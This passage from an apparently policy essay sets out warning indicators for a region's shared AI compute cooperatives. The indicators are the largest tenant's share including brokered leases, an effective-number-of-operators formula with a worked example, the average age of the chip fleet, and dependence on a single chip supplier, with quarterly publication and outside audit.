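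Even if OpenAI never cut the region off, the region would benefit when contracts came up for renewal, as the farmers did. A region that can replace its supplier within a day can refuse a price rise or a demand for patients' data.

### Warning signs to monitor

The region could follow all these rules and still lose control gradually, so it needs figures that would reveal this early. The limits in the table are judgements for this scheme, and another region might reasonably choose different ones.

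| Figure | How to measure it | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Share leased to the largest tenant | Its chip-hours, including affiliates, divided by all available chip-hours | Above 20%, or rising for a year |
| Number of independent operators | Count the organisations that can decide what the machines run | Below 10 |
| Age of the fleet | Average years since installation, weighted by compute | Above 2.5 years |
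| Share of chips from one supplier | Its share of the fleet's H100-equivalents | Above 60% |

The largest tenant's share has to include compute it gets through brokers. If five cloud companies each rented 10% of the region's machines and supplied them all to Anthropic, each lease would look small, but Anthropic would be using half the region's compute.

Counting operators by name can mislead in a similar way, as it did with AntPool's associates. A better figure is the "effective number" of operators, which gives more weight to large ones:

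effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each operator's share)

With 50 equal operators, the effective number is 50. If 20 cooperatives broke the rules and hired the same manager, the region would still have 31 operators by name, but their effective number would be:

1 ÷ (0.40² + 30 × 0.02²) ≈ 5.8

A rise in the average age of a region's chips is an early sign of money trouble. A region that replaces a quarter of its chips each year has chips that are about two years old on average. If it stops buying, that average rises by almost a year every year, long before residents notice slower answers.

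The limit on a single supplier will be the hardest to meet, because the cooperatives have few options besides Nvidia and AMD. TSMC makes the processors for both, so the region should also record which factory made each chip.

The cooperatives should publish these figures every quarter. An outside auditor should verify the operator count by checking who can log in to the machines, because a manager who had taken over 20 cooperatives would have an incentive to report 20 separate operators.
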